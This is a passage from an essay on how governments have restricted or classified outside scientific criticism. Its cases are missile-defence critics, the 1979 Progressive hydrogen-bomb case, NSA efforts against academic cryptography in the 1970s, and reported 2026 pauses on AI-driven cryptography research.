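The APS wanted an unclassified report. On September 25, 1986, the group sent the Pentagon more than 800 typed pages that it believed were unclassified. In December the missile defence office replied that about half was classified. Members went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph, and in many places substituted their own calculations or references to published work. Lawyers and classification officers from across the government, including the State Department and all three military services, then read it.

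On March 21, 1987, Patel received a version of the report with so much cut that the group refused to accept it. He negotiated some of the material back in, and the APS published the report on April 23. Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons* (1987) describes these events and quotes a member who said that some of the missile defence staff had pushed hard to get the report out.

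The review took nearly seven months and removed some evidence, but left the main findings intact. Gregory Canavan of the Los Alamos laboratory responded to them with a 70-page paper, and that November he debated the co-chairs in Physics Today's *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (1987). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (Holmes, 1987) that the group had not substantiated its claims about how long the research would take or how easily an enemy could destroy weapons in space. Readers who shared that complaint could not tell whether the group had lacked the evidence or the Pentagon had removed it.

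### Scoring the Patriot from television

In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army's Patriot became the first missile defence used in combat. Patriots engaged about 44 of the Scud missiles Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and on television they seemed almost never to miss. The Army put their success rate at 96 percent in March 1991, 69 percent in May and 59 percent in April 1992. These figures come from *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), by a panel the APS set up to examine the dispute.

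Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, helped start that dispute. He had supported the magazine in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case. In a winter 1991–92 article, he used Israeli press reports to show that Scuds had done more damage after the Patriots arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96 percent success rate.

Postol and his colleague George Lewis then collected news footage of the interceptions. A video camera takes thirty frames a second, and a Scud about 11 kilometres up moves roughly 70 metres between frames. A Patriot has to explode within about 10 metres to destroy the warhead. The footage was therefore much too coarse to prove a hit, but it could show when a Patriot had missed by a wide margin.

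They put a ruler on the screen and measured how far the Scud jumped from one frame to the next, and how far it was from the Patriot's fireball in the first frame that showed the explosion. The Patriot might have exploded just after the previous frame, so the Scud could have moved as much as one jump since then. If the measured distance was three jumps, or about 210 metres, the Patriot would have missed by at least two jumps, or about 140 metres. The camera's angle makes little difference, because it shortens both distances in the same proportion.

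In the clearest footage, 24 of 32 attempts missed by three jumps or more. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Postol and Lewis looked for other evidence, such as whether the warhead went on to explode on the ground. They scored 29 engagements in all, including those with poorer footage. They counted 28 failures and no successes, and could not decide about the remaining one.

The Army and Raytheon, which made the Patriot, said that no one could score engagements from news footage. The physicist Peter Zimmerman argued that the frame rate was too low and that a flash on the ground might be burning fuel. Sullivan and colleagues found such objections "largely wanting", though they rejected Postol and Lewis's explanation of why the falling warheads glowed so brightly. They did not score the Patriot themselves and could not compare individual engagements with the Army's scores,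 which were still classified.

Some reviewers inside the government had seen the Army's data. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service reported in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992) that radar tracking printouts existed for only about a fifth of the warheads the Army said it had destroyed. According to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*, he testified in the House that the evidence behind the Army's 1991 figures was good enough to claim just one destroyed warhead. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence for only about four of the eleven kills in which the Army had most confidence. These reviews show that the Army claimed far more kills than its evidence supported, though they do not prove that every Patriot missed.

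Raytheon officials argued that Postol's article drew on classified material. Postol had a clearance as a part-time government consultant and had attended two secret briefings on the Patriot at Raytheon, but he said he had used only public sources. In March 1992 a Pentagon investigator came to his office and told him the article was considered classified and that he could lose his clearance if he discussed his findings in public. Postol testified to Congress anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him* reports that the Pentagon dropped the inquiry a week after the hearing because it could not tell whether he had relied on secrets or on his own knowledge of physics. An Army spokesman denied any intimidation.

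Postol's clearance had made him easier to threaten. A physicist without one could have published the same calculations, and nobody could have suggested that they came from a Raytheon briefing.

### A letter that became secret

In the spring of 2000 Postol met Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had accused her former employer, the contractor TRW, of faking results for a national missile defence system. She said the system's interceptor could not tell warheads from decoys. Schwartz gave him a censored copy of an official review of her claims. The review's summary supported TRW, but Postol thought its data did not. On May 11 he wrote to the White House alleging fraud and enclosed the review. The Pentagon's missile defence office classified the letter.

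On June 21 three security officers arrived at MIT with a secret document for Postol to read. Reading it would have given him official notice that his enclosures contained classified information. He refused because he believed he would then be unable to criticise the system in public.

GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) found that the Pentagon had followed the rules. A military investigator had redacted the review poorly before giving it to Schwartz, and had not sent it to the missile defence office for checking. Information released by mistake is not automatically declassified. Postol told GAO that, after hearing that officials were classifying his material, he had looked again and thought some information might have been released by accident. The officials therefore had a real reason to act. But GAO was judging whether they had followed procedure, and their reason for classifying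 the letter did not make Postol's criticism wrong.

Postol wrote another letter in 2001, this time to GAO, and the missile defence office classified that too. The Pentagon told MIT to confiscate the review from him and investigate how he got it. The Associated Press' *Missile-Defense System Critic Says He's a Target* reports that MIT had not done so by that September, and that its president publicly defended Postol's right to criticise missile defence.

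The Pentagon could also restrict a critical report without classifying it. Its own testing office completed one on national missile defence in August 2000. The department gave the report to Congress the following May and asked that the public not see it, although the department had never claimed the report contained classified information, according to the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*.

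### The limits of relying on cleared critics

Cleared critics are a weak safeguard if there are few of them, the government chooses them, and they cannot show all their evidence. The President's committee had only about eighteen members, and most of those serving in 1969 did as the administration asked and kept their views on Safeguard private. Presidents and agencies decided who got access and could take it away. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser and an opponent of the system, admitted in Time's *The ABM* that people arguing about it lacked vital data, and said, "So we just pick some numbers that seem rational."

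Still, these critics won important arguments, usually when other people could check at least part of what they said. Readers who knew some physics could follow Garwin and Bethe's argument about balloons, and anyone with the news footage could measure how far a Patriot had missed. A clearance mattered most when officials misdescribed a secret document, as Foster did in 1970, because only someone who had read it could contradict them. A classified test of an AI model would leave outsiders no news footage to measure, so critics would depend much more on people like Drell and Goldberger.

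The dispute over TRW's interceptor was harder for outsiders to judge because the evidence came from the government's own test. By September 2001 the review had been circulating on the internet for at least a year. But the Associated Press noted that people with clearances, including many of those best able to say whether Postol was right, could not discuss it publicly.

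## The Progressive magazine and the hydrogen bomb article of 1979

The government had classified one of Postol's letters before. In 1979 he worked at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with the physicists Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh and George Stanford. The four wrote to a senator about a court case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the AEC's weapons work and funded Argonne, declared the letter secret.

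The Progressive was a left-leaning monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. The case began when it asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, to write about government secrecy, and he decided to find out how a hydrogen bomb works.

### How an outsider worked it out

Morland had taken a few science courses at university, served in the air force, and worked as a commercial pilot and a carpenter. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that he spent six months visiting weapons factories and museums, reading the Congressional Record and interviewing Energy Department officials. According to Wilson, he also talked to weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped find the workable design in 1951.

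It was public knowledge in 1950 that an atomic bomb would have to set off the hydrogen bomb, but the government still kept secret how the first explosion triggers the second. Morland worked out the general arrangement and drew it, but he did not have the sizes, proportions or exact shapes that a designer would need.

He thought ordinary citizens needed this information to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons. Samuel Day, the managing editor, argued more specifically that the mystique around the bomb did little to stop foreign governments but kept Americans from questioning the people who built it. Voters who think only cleared experts can understand the bomb are unlikely to argue with those experts about how many bombs the country needs.

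In February 1979 Day sent a draft to the four Argonne scientists, who then knew no secrets about hydrogen bombs. They found serious technical errors, along with some ideas that were new to them but that any competent physicist working on the problem would probably reach. A country starting from the article would still need to spend billions of dollars on development. Most of the four saw no harm in publishing it, but they also felt that Morland could attack secrecy with far less detail. Stanford worried that the article might make the bomb seem less forbidding and prompt some government to begin work on one.

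George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, saw another copy and called the magazine to urge it not to publish. When the editors refused, he gave his copy to the Energy Department. The editors then sent the department their final version and asked it to check the facts. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined, and on March 8 the government sued.

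### The government's argument

The government wanted a prior restraint, an order that stops publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts apply a strong presumption against such orders.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which allows it to ask a court to prevent a criminal disclosure of Restricted Data. The lawyer Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that, under the born-secret rule, the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information in the article. In a brief quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, the government wrote that even Morland's original work would be "classified at birth".

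The magazine replied that Morland's facts were already public. The government conceded that some were, but said that nobody had published a correct account of the American design, and that scattered public facts could become secret when someone put them together.

The AEC had censored Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but he supported the government. He swore that Morland's manuscript described the essential design and that he did not believe scientists outside government weapons programmes knew it. In an affidavit for the magazine, Postol cited Bethe's article as evidence of what was already public.

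### Judge Warren's decision

Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, temporarily barred publication on March 9, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, an order meant to last until a full trial. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) found that the article contained vital ideas that were not public and that could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" in developing a hydrogen bomb. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also requires a large industry and many skilled people.

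He had a good example of how long scientists can follow a wrong approach. In the late 1930s, a team of French physicists calculating a nuclear chain reaction failed to fully account for how the neutrons released by splitting atoms can split more atoms. That process is what makes it a chain reaction, yet no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979, about twenty-six years after the first American one, which also suggested that the idea was less obvious than the magazine claimed.

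The magazine's best precedent was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. Warren saw three differences. The Vietnam study covered events at least three years old, while Morland's article described a working weapon. In the earlier case, the government had not shown that publication would do much more than embarrass it. The difference Warren called "most vital" was that no statute had authorised an injunction in 1971, whereas the Atomic Energy Act did.

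The Act mattered because Justice Byron White, who voted for the newspapers, had left room for an injunction if Congress provided "express and appropriately limited" authority. The magazine's lawyers said the Act's authority was neither express nor appropriately limited. The Act banned people from communicating, transmitting or disclosing Restricted Data but did not mention publishing, and it covered almost everything about nuclear weapons. Warren ruled that the three verbs included publishing in a magazine and that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad.

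Warren also ruled that he could have stopped the article without the Act, because the government had met the test that Justice Potter Stewart set out in the Pentagon Papers case. That test requires the government to show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people. This is the weakest part of Warren's decision, because he found only that the article "could possibly" let another country move faster. That country would still have to fund a programme, solve the remaining problems, and build and test a bomb, which would take years. Such harm might be irreparable, but it is hard to call it immediate. Another justice in the Pentagon Papers case, William Brennan, had written that courts could not stop publication because of what "could", "might" or "may" happen.

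Warren's real reason was probably what he called the "disparity of risk". A later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. This is a serious argument, and a judge who found the two sides' experts equally convincing might well choose the mistake that could be corrected. But it covers only how bad the two mistakes would be, not how likely they are. Almost any accurate article about nuclear weapons has a tiny chance of contributing to a war, so a judge who ignored the odds could stop nearly all of them.

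### Experts who could not speak freely

The question before Warren was largely technical. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested that he appoint a panel of independent experts, and three of the Argonne scientists supported the idea in an affidavit. He declined because he thought a panel would only add to the conflicting opinions he already had.

On the day of the injunction, Judge Warren first offered the two sides mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had urged. The Federation's founders had argued in 1945 that there was no secret to keep, but the Federation now warned the magazine that the article could damage both arms control and press freedom. Each side would propose two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives, and Warren would choose four mediators from the eight nominees and add a lawyer or retired judge. He required all five to obtain clearances,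 so the government would have had to approve the mediators of its own dispute. The parties did not agree to mediation, and he issued the injunction.

The magazine had found some experts who already knew the secrets. Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, gave affidavits for it, and Kidder had once had major responsibilities for designing hydrogen bombs. But a court order of March 14 kept sensitive filings secret, so the public saw only part of the debate. When the magazine printed extracts from both sides' affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, it had to mark the passages it had deleted. DeVolpi and colleagues recall that many people who made statements about the article had never read it.

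DeVolpi and Marsh needed clearances to help the defence with the secret filings. The department granted the clearances and arranged for the two to store the documents at Argonne. The scientists thanked the department and the laboratory for letting them speak and reported "no hint of pressure" to stop. This is good evidence that the government did not set out to silence them. It was still a problem that two expert witnesses for the defence needed their opponent's permission to read the evidence.

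According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, when the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, the government classified his opinion on the request, and they could not get permission to read it.

### The letter to Senator Glenn

On April 25 the four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, to complain about the government's carelessness. Before the lawsuit, they could not tell how close Morland's drawings came to a real weapon. Then the government filed public affidavits. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, swore that the article was generally correct about how the bomb works. Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, swore that it went "far beyond any other publication" in identifying the American design. With these affidavits, a foreign scientist could treat Morland's guesses as confirmed.

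Norris Bradbury had foreseen this problem in 1946, when he advised the War Department to say nothing about the Philadelphia physicists' book. The government's own security rules barred weapons experts from confirming or denying such articles. The Energy Department maintained that Rosengren's statement was unclassified.

After five or six weeks, Glenn's subcommittee asked the department to comment on the letter, and the department classified it. Classification hid the complaint more than the facts behind it, because the affidavits were still public. There was some reason for secrecy, since a list of the government's slips could help a foreign reader find them. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper in Berkeley, defied the government and printed the letter. The department kept it officially secret until March 19, 1980, the day before a House subcommittee hearing on the case.

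### Charles Hansen and the government's retreat

In the spring of 1979 the magazine's side learned that two weapons reports, which officials had declassified by mistake, had been available on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Both sides agreed that one report contained everything the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

Warren refused in June to lift the injunction. He ruled that a mistake does not put information in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports. His first point matches the rule later used against Doyle and Postol, and it is reasonable because officials should be able to limit the damage from an error. But it kept an American magazine from printing a secret that a foreign agent might already have copied from a library shelf.

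The Supreme Court declined in July to speed up the magazine's appeal because the magazine had been slow to file. By the time the appeals court heard the case on September 13, the government was also arguing that the First Amendment did not cover technical information. If judges had accepted that argument, the government could have censored an engineer's criticism of a reactor more easily than an editorial about it.

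Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California, had meanwhile held a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department, and the first one it classified would win. On August 27 he wrote an eighteen-page letter to Senator Charles Percy, with copies to other members of Congress and several newspapers. He described a design he had pieced together without seeing Morland's, and asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent officials who he claimed had revealed secrets themselves.

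The department classified this letter as well, and on September 15 a court barred the Daily Californian from printing it. The next day the Madison Press Connection, a small newspaper, printed the letter. Officials had not known the paper had a copy. On September 17 the government announced that it was giving up because the secret was out. The Progressive ran Morland's article as the cover story of its November issue. *The H-Bomb Case*, a retrospective, counts six months and nineteen days of censorship.

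In September 1979, the press reported that officials suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets to the people who wrote the hydrogen bomb articles. DeVolpi and Marsh, who were cleared to compare Hansen's letter with the government's secret briefs, could not find the similarities officials had alleged. In December, Livermore began investigating whether DeWitt had mishandled classified information, partly because of an affidavit he had written for the magazine. The Justice Department announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

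### Whether the article was worth publishing

Warren could find "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear weapons. The secretaries of state and defence told him the article would help the hydrogen bomb spread. A hostile commentary from 1979, *The H-Bomb Secret Article*, asked why a magazine that had campaigned for disarmament was so eager to print the article.

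The danger was probably small but real. The article could save time only for a country that already had atomic bombs and a large weapons industry, and wanted to build a much bigger bomb. Proliferation experts had paid little attention to the move from atomic to hydrogen bombs. The House Committee on Government Operations cites a survey of six major studies of proliferation published since 1974, none of which had a chapter on hydrogen bombs. That may be because a country with atomic bombs is already dangerous enough. It is hard to check whether the article helped anyone, since a government that had used it would have no reason to say so.

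Warren was right about the debate over the arms race, because a citizen can decide whether the country has too many hydrogen bombs without knowing how one works. The Argonne scientists had said much the same about the draft. But Morland was also arguing that the government's secrecy did not work, and the technical details were his evidence. If he had written only that an amateur could discover the secret, officials could have replied that he had got it wrong. The government then supported his argument by suing, and anyone who read Brown's affidavit knew that Morland had worked out the secret without seeing a single drawing.

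### What the courts left undecided

No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can constitutionally apply the born-secret rule to a private person who worked from public sources. Warren had upheld the Act as it applied to Morland's article, but only in a preliminary order, and he did not discuss the born-secret idea by name. The entry for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only that the court dismissed the appeal on October 1. Warren refused to strike his orders from the record, so a future government can still cite them, though no other court has to follow them.

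Even a win for the magazine would not have settled how the born-secret rule applies to new discoveries, because Morland had rediscovered something the government already knew and had classified. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes such disputes from those over "qualitatively new inventions", where a private person discovers something the government does not have. New discoveries are a harder case for the rule, and they would be the more common case if Congress wrote a similar rule for AI research.

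The House committee looked into these issues in 1980 but withheld judgment on the Progressive case. The government had refused to answer many of its questions while the case was open, and the newly released court files had not arrived by the committee's deadline. The committee promised findings on the case later.

Energy Department witnesses said that the law did not forbid having Restricted Data, and the committee concluded that the government could not make private citizens submit such information for clearance. A private person with an idea about nuclear weapons could therefore break the law by publishing it without asking the government first, but The Progressive had asked and ended up in court.

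Inventors had less freedom. Anyone who made an invention useful for producing nuclear material or atomic energy had to apply for a patent or report the invention to the department. If the inventor applied, the department could request an order keeping the application secret. The previous year, it had renewed 1,117 such orders. Most covered the government's own inventions, but 76 covered privately owned applications.

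The department told the committee that the born-secret rule was as vital as ever and that the Act had been "an effective legal mechanism" in the two hydrogen bomb cases. Representative Paul McCloskey pointed out that the information had come out anyway. He asked Eric Fygi, a department lawyer, whether its real weapon was the threat of using the law rather than the law itself. "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases," Fygi replied. McCloskey then suggested that by keeping the threat alive without testing it in court, the department was trying to discourage scientists from speaking. Fygi said this might be a consequence but was not "any deliberate policy".

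## The NSA and cryptography research in the 1970s and in 2026

In July 1977 an engineer named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, that its journals and conferences might be breaking arms export law, which covered cryptography, the science of making codes, and technical information about it. As Meyer read the law, a professor might first need a licence to describe a new code to an audience that included foreigners. He wrote from his home address and did not say that he worked for the National Security Agency, but the journal Science soon found out.

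After the Second World War, the NSA had cryptography research almost to itself until the 1970s, when a few academics who didn't need security clearances began publishing important work.

### What the academics had found

Two people who wanted to write to each other in code used to have to exchange a secret key safely beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University explained how strangers could skip this step. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, the best-known system of this kind, in which each user publishes one key and keeps another private.

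A small example shows how it works. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, with instructions to cube each message. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret power. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and their security depends on nobody knowing a fast way to split them. A mathematical weakness in such a system would be a shortcut to breaking it.

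The academics also checked the government's own cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed with advice from the NSA. It used 56-bit keys, so there were about 72 million billion possible keys. Diffie and Hellman argued in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, could test them all in about 20 hours. They put its cost at $20 million, which a large government could afford. Officials disputed the estimate, but anyone could redo the arithmetic because the government had published the standard. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

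### The effect of Meyer's letter

Scientific American had told readers they could write to MIT for a free copy of the RSA paper, and thousands did. Because of the letter, MIT stopped sending out the paper for several months while its lawyers considered the export rules. The letter also affected two of Hellman's students, who were due to speak at a conference at Cornell University that October. A Stanford lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented their work while they stood beside him.

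Nobody was silenced for long. MIT eventually mailed the papers, and no one faced charges over the conference. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. He may well have, but the law he cited was real, and a researcher who opened the letter in 1977 could not have known that he wrote it on his own initiative.

The law was also weaker than Meyer implied. In May 1978 John Harmon, a senior Justice Department lawyer, told the President's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography. The rules amounted to a prior restraint without the safeguards that courts require. But Harmon's opinion did not become widely known until a House subcommittee looked into the subject in 1980. For about two years, the government had legal advice that would have reassured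 the people Meyer had frightened.

### Secrecy orders

The government could control inventors more directly. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed an encryption device with money from the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian research. After his university's patent foundation applied for a patent, he received an order in April 1978 forbidding him to discuss the invention, under threat of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

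Secrecy orders on patent applications rest on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office shows an application to any defence agency it is likely to concern. If the head of an agency, or someone acting for him, believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must impose secrecy and cannot lift it until the agency agrees. The House Committee on Government Operations found this test looser than the one for classifying documents, which at least required a reasonable expectation of damage. By 1980 the board that handled these matters for the armed services had requested more than 41,000 orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate.

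President Carter's classification rules barred officials from classifying private research that drew on no government secrets until the government acquired a stake in it. The rules made an exception for the Invention Secrecy Act, so an outsider's idea was safe from classification until the outsider tried to patent it. The committee pointed out that these outsiders, whom staff at the armed services' board called "John Does", could either publish and give up patent protection, or apply for a patent and risk losing the idea to the government. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 such claims since 1945.

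Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested in public, and the government withdrew the order in June 1978. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, attributed the order to a bureaucratic mistake. Carl Nicolai, who had invented an inexpensive voice scrambler with three friends in Seattle, received an order that same April but had no chancellor to protest for him. The government didn't lift his order until October. Two cases prove little, but they fit the committee's finding that the system burdened outsiders most.

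The secrecy orders sometimes covered work that was already public. In January 1987 the Patent Office, acting for the Army, imposed one on Shamir and two colleagues at the Weizmann Institute. They were not Americans, had done the work in Israel and had already described it at conferences. The order lasted a few days, and the NSA reportedly helped get it rescinded.

### Review by invitation

Inman thought the academics were a danger to his agency because they might publish a code that foreign governments would adopt and the NSA could not break, or a method of attack that worked on American codes. He wanted legal power to review papers before publication. In the summer of 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that the NSA would pay for part of his next grant. Adleman did not want the agency's money, in case it came with control over his results, and told a reporter. The foundation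 went on supporting him.

Inman then asked universities to help him find a compromise. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, with Hellman and Davida among its members, proposed a voluntary system in February 1981. An author would send a paper to the NSA, which would say whether it objected and, as far as it could, explain why. The author could ignore the advice. Davida dissented because he thought researchers should not have to prove to an agency with an interest in weak codes that their work was harmless.

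The NSA adopted the system. Some authors sent in papers, the agency rarely asked for changes, and many cryptographers never took part. The system was far less coercive than the review that Los Alamos imposed on its employees, because authors could refuse without penalty. It probably delayed or weakened very little published work, though a polite request can put more pressure on a young researcher who hopes for a government grant than on a tenured professor.

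The wider argument about scientific secrecy ended, on paper, in September 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It set the policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security required control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify the research rather than create a vaguer category of restriction.

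The directive has two gaps that matter for AI. It leaves existing laws in place, including those on exports and invention secrecy. It also defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research, which companies keep to themselves. The directive protects people like a professor who uses a federal grant to attack a cipher and plans to publish, but probably not an Anthropic employee who does the same thing with an unreleased model at the company's expense.

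### What came of leaving the field open

British government mathematicians invented public-key cryptography before the Americans did. James Ellis had the basic idea by 1970, and Clifford Cocks found what amounts to RSA in 1973. Their employer kept the work secret until 1997, by which time the public versions were protecting credit card numbers in web browsers. Secrecy kept the idea from foreign governments for a few years at most, and shops and banks had to rely on the public versions because the British work never reached them.

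Open scrutiny also changed how governments choose ciphers. When the Data Encryption Standard became outdated, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a public contest in which rival teams tried to break one another's designs. Two Belgians won, and the U.S. government adopted their cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001 and approved it for Top Secret information in 2003.

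By 1974, IBM's designers had discovered a powerful method of attack and strengthened the Data Encryption Standard against it, but they kept quiet after talking to the NSA. Critics wrongly suspected the agency of planting a weakness in the cipher. Academics rediscovered the method around 1990. The secrecy did harm, because designers who had never heard of the attack published ciphers that it could break.

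Outside researchers did not always prevail when they were right. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had championed. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed from the published standard that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew the generator only after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Castro (2026) recounts in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that those leaks revealed how the NSA had secretly worked to undermine cryptographic protections.

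### Weaknesses found with AI

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a cut-down version of AES. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could describe them openly.

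Outsiders could check these results, though not equally well. The attack on HAWK ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that anyone can run the code for such an attack and see whether it recovers the keys. A method that speeds up an attack is harder to judge when the attack is still too slow to finish. A computer can check a proof that the method works, but an expert may still have to confirm that the theorem means what it seems to mean.

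Much less is public about what came next. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause.

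The New York Times reported the request on December 3. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei was not sure that all three had.

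All of this comes from unnamed people, and on December 8 Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the reports of a requested pause. Even if the NSA isn't slowing AI overall, it could still have made a request about one narrow kind of research. Some such request is likely, because several separate news organisations have given similar accounts, but nobody has published a letter, and the details may be wrong. Anthropic released new papers on lattice cryptography, another branch of the field, on November 30. It may have finished that work before any pause began, or the pause may have been narrower than the sources suggest.

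In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They neither announced nor denied a pause.

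It does announce that both companies are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Suppose a mathematician in Toronto suspects that a common cipher has a flaw and wants to use a commercial model to look for it, as she used one for her last paper. A criminal would type much the same request, and unless the companies can tell the two requests apart, she will have to do without the model. The companies do not explain how far the safeguards on internal models will limit their own researchers.

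Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. One source said some foreign cryptographers faced having their own work classified, which would bar them from reading it. These are proposals, and Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant them as binding rules or who would enforce them.

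### The argument over delay

Replacing encryption takes years. A bank has to find every program, cash machine and supplier's device that uses the old encryption, and some devices may not support a new kind. The government wants organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist the quantum computers that may one day break RSA. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect NIST's standards for it, and they have brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they published the attacks now, criminals could start using them long before most organisations had switched.

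That is a strong case for withholding an attack, and few cryptographers would object. Knodel (2026) argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She was writing just after ten days of rumours had made it seem that "the sky was falling".

Justifying a halt to the research itself needs a further argument, and the best one is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. If the research stops, there are no new discoveries to steal. AI companies guard their own secrets, and if officials think they do it badly, a pause allows time to improve security. VandeHei thought the government's handling of the matter "smart, proactive thinking". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that the government was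 right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees it.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the case for withholding attacks but opposes stopping research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, Goldwasser (2026) welcomes coordination between the companies, security agencies and researchers, and thinks discoveries that threaten working systems need careful disclosure. But she does not believe a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. If American researchers stop looking for flaws, a rival may find one and tell nobody. She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

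The harm a pause does to a lab's lead depends on how close its rivals are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, Anthropic gave up about two-thirds of its lead in this area. The source may have wanted the pause to look damaging, and models that are 90 days behind in general ability may not be 90 days behind in code-breaking. Still, a long pause is hard to defend when a rival is that close. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

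Goldwasser has the stronger argument about anything longer than a short pause. Defenders need to know which codes are failing and how fast, and they learn that from people who try to break them. The fear of theft is reasonable, but it is a better reason to keep the work on well-guarded computers than to abandon it.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest because it both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. A weakness that nobody else knows about could be useful to it. Nothing public suggests that it wants to exploit these findings, and it has urged people to abandon the old codes, which would make little sense if it wanted those codes to stay vulnerable. But if it had the right to see every discovery first, it could choose each time whether to exploit it.

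### Who can check that there is no immediate threat

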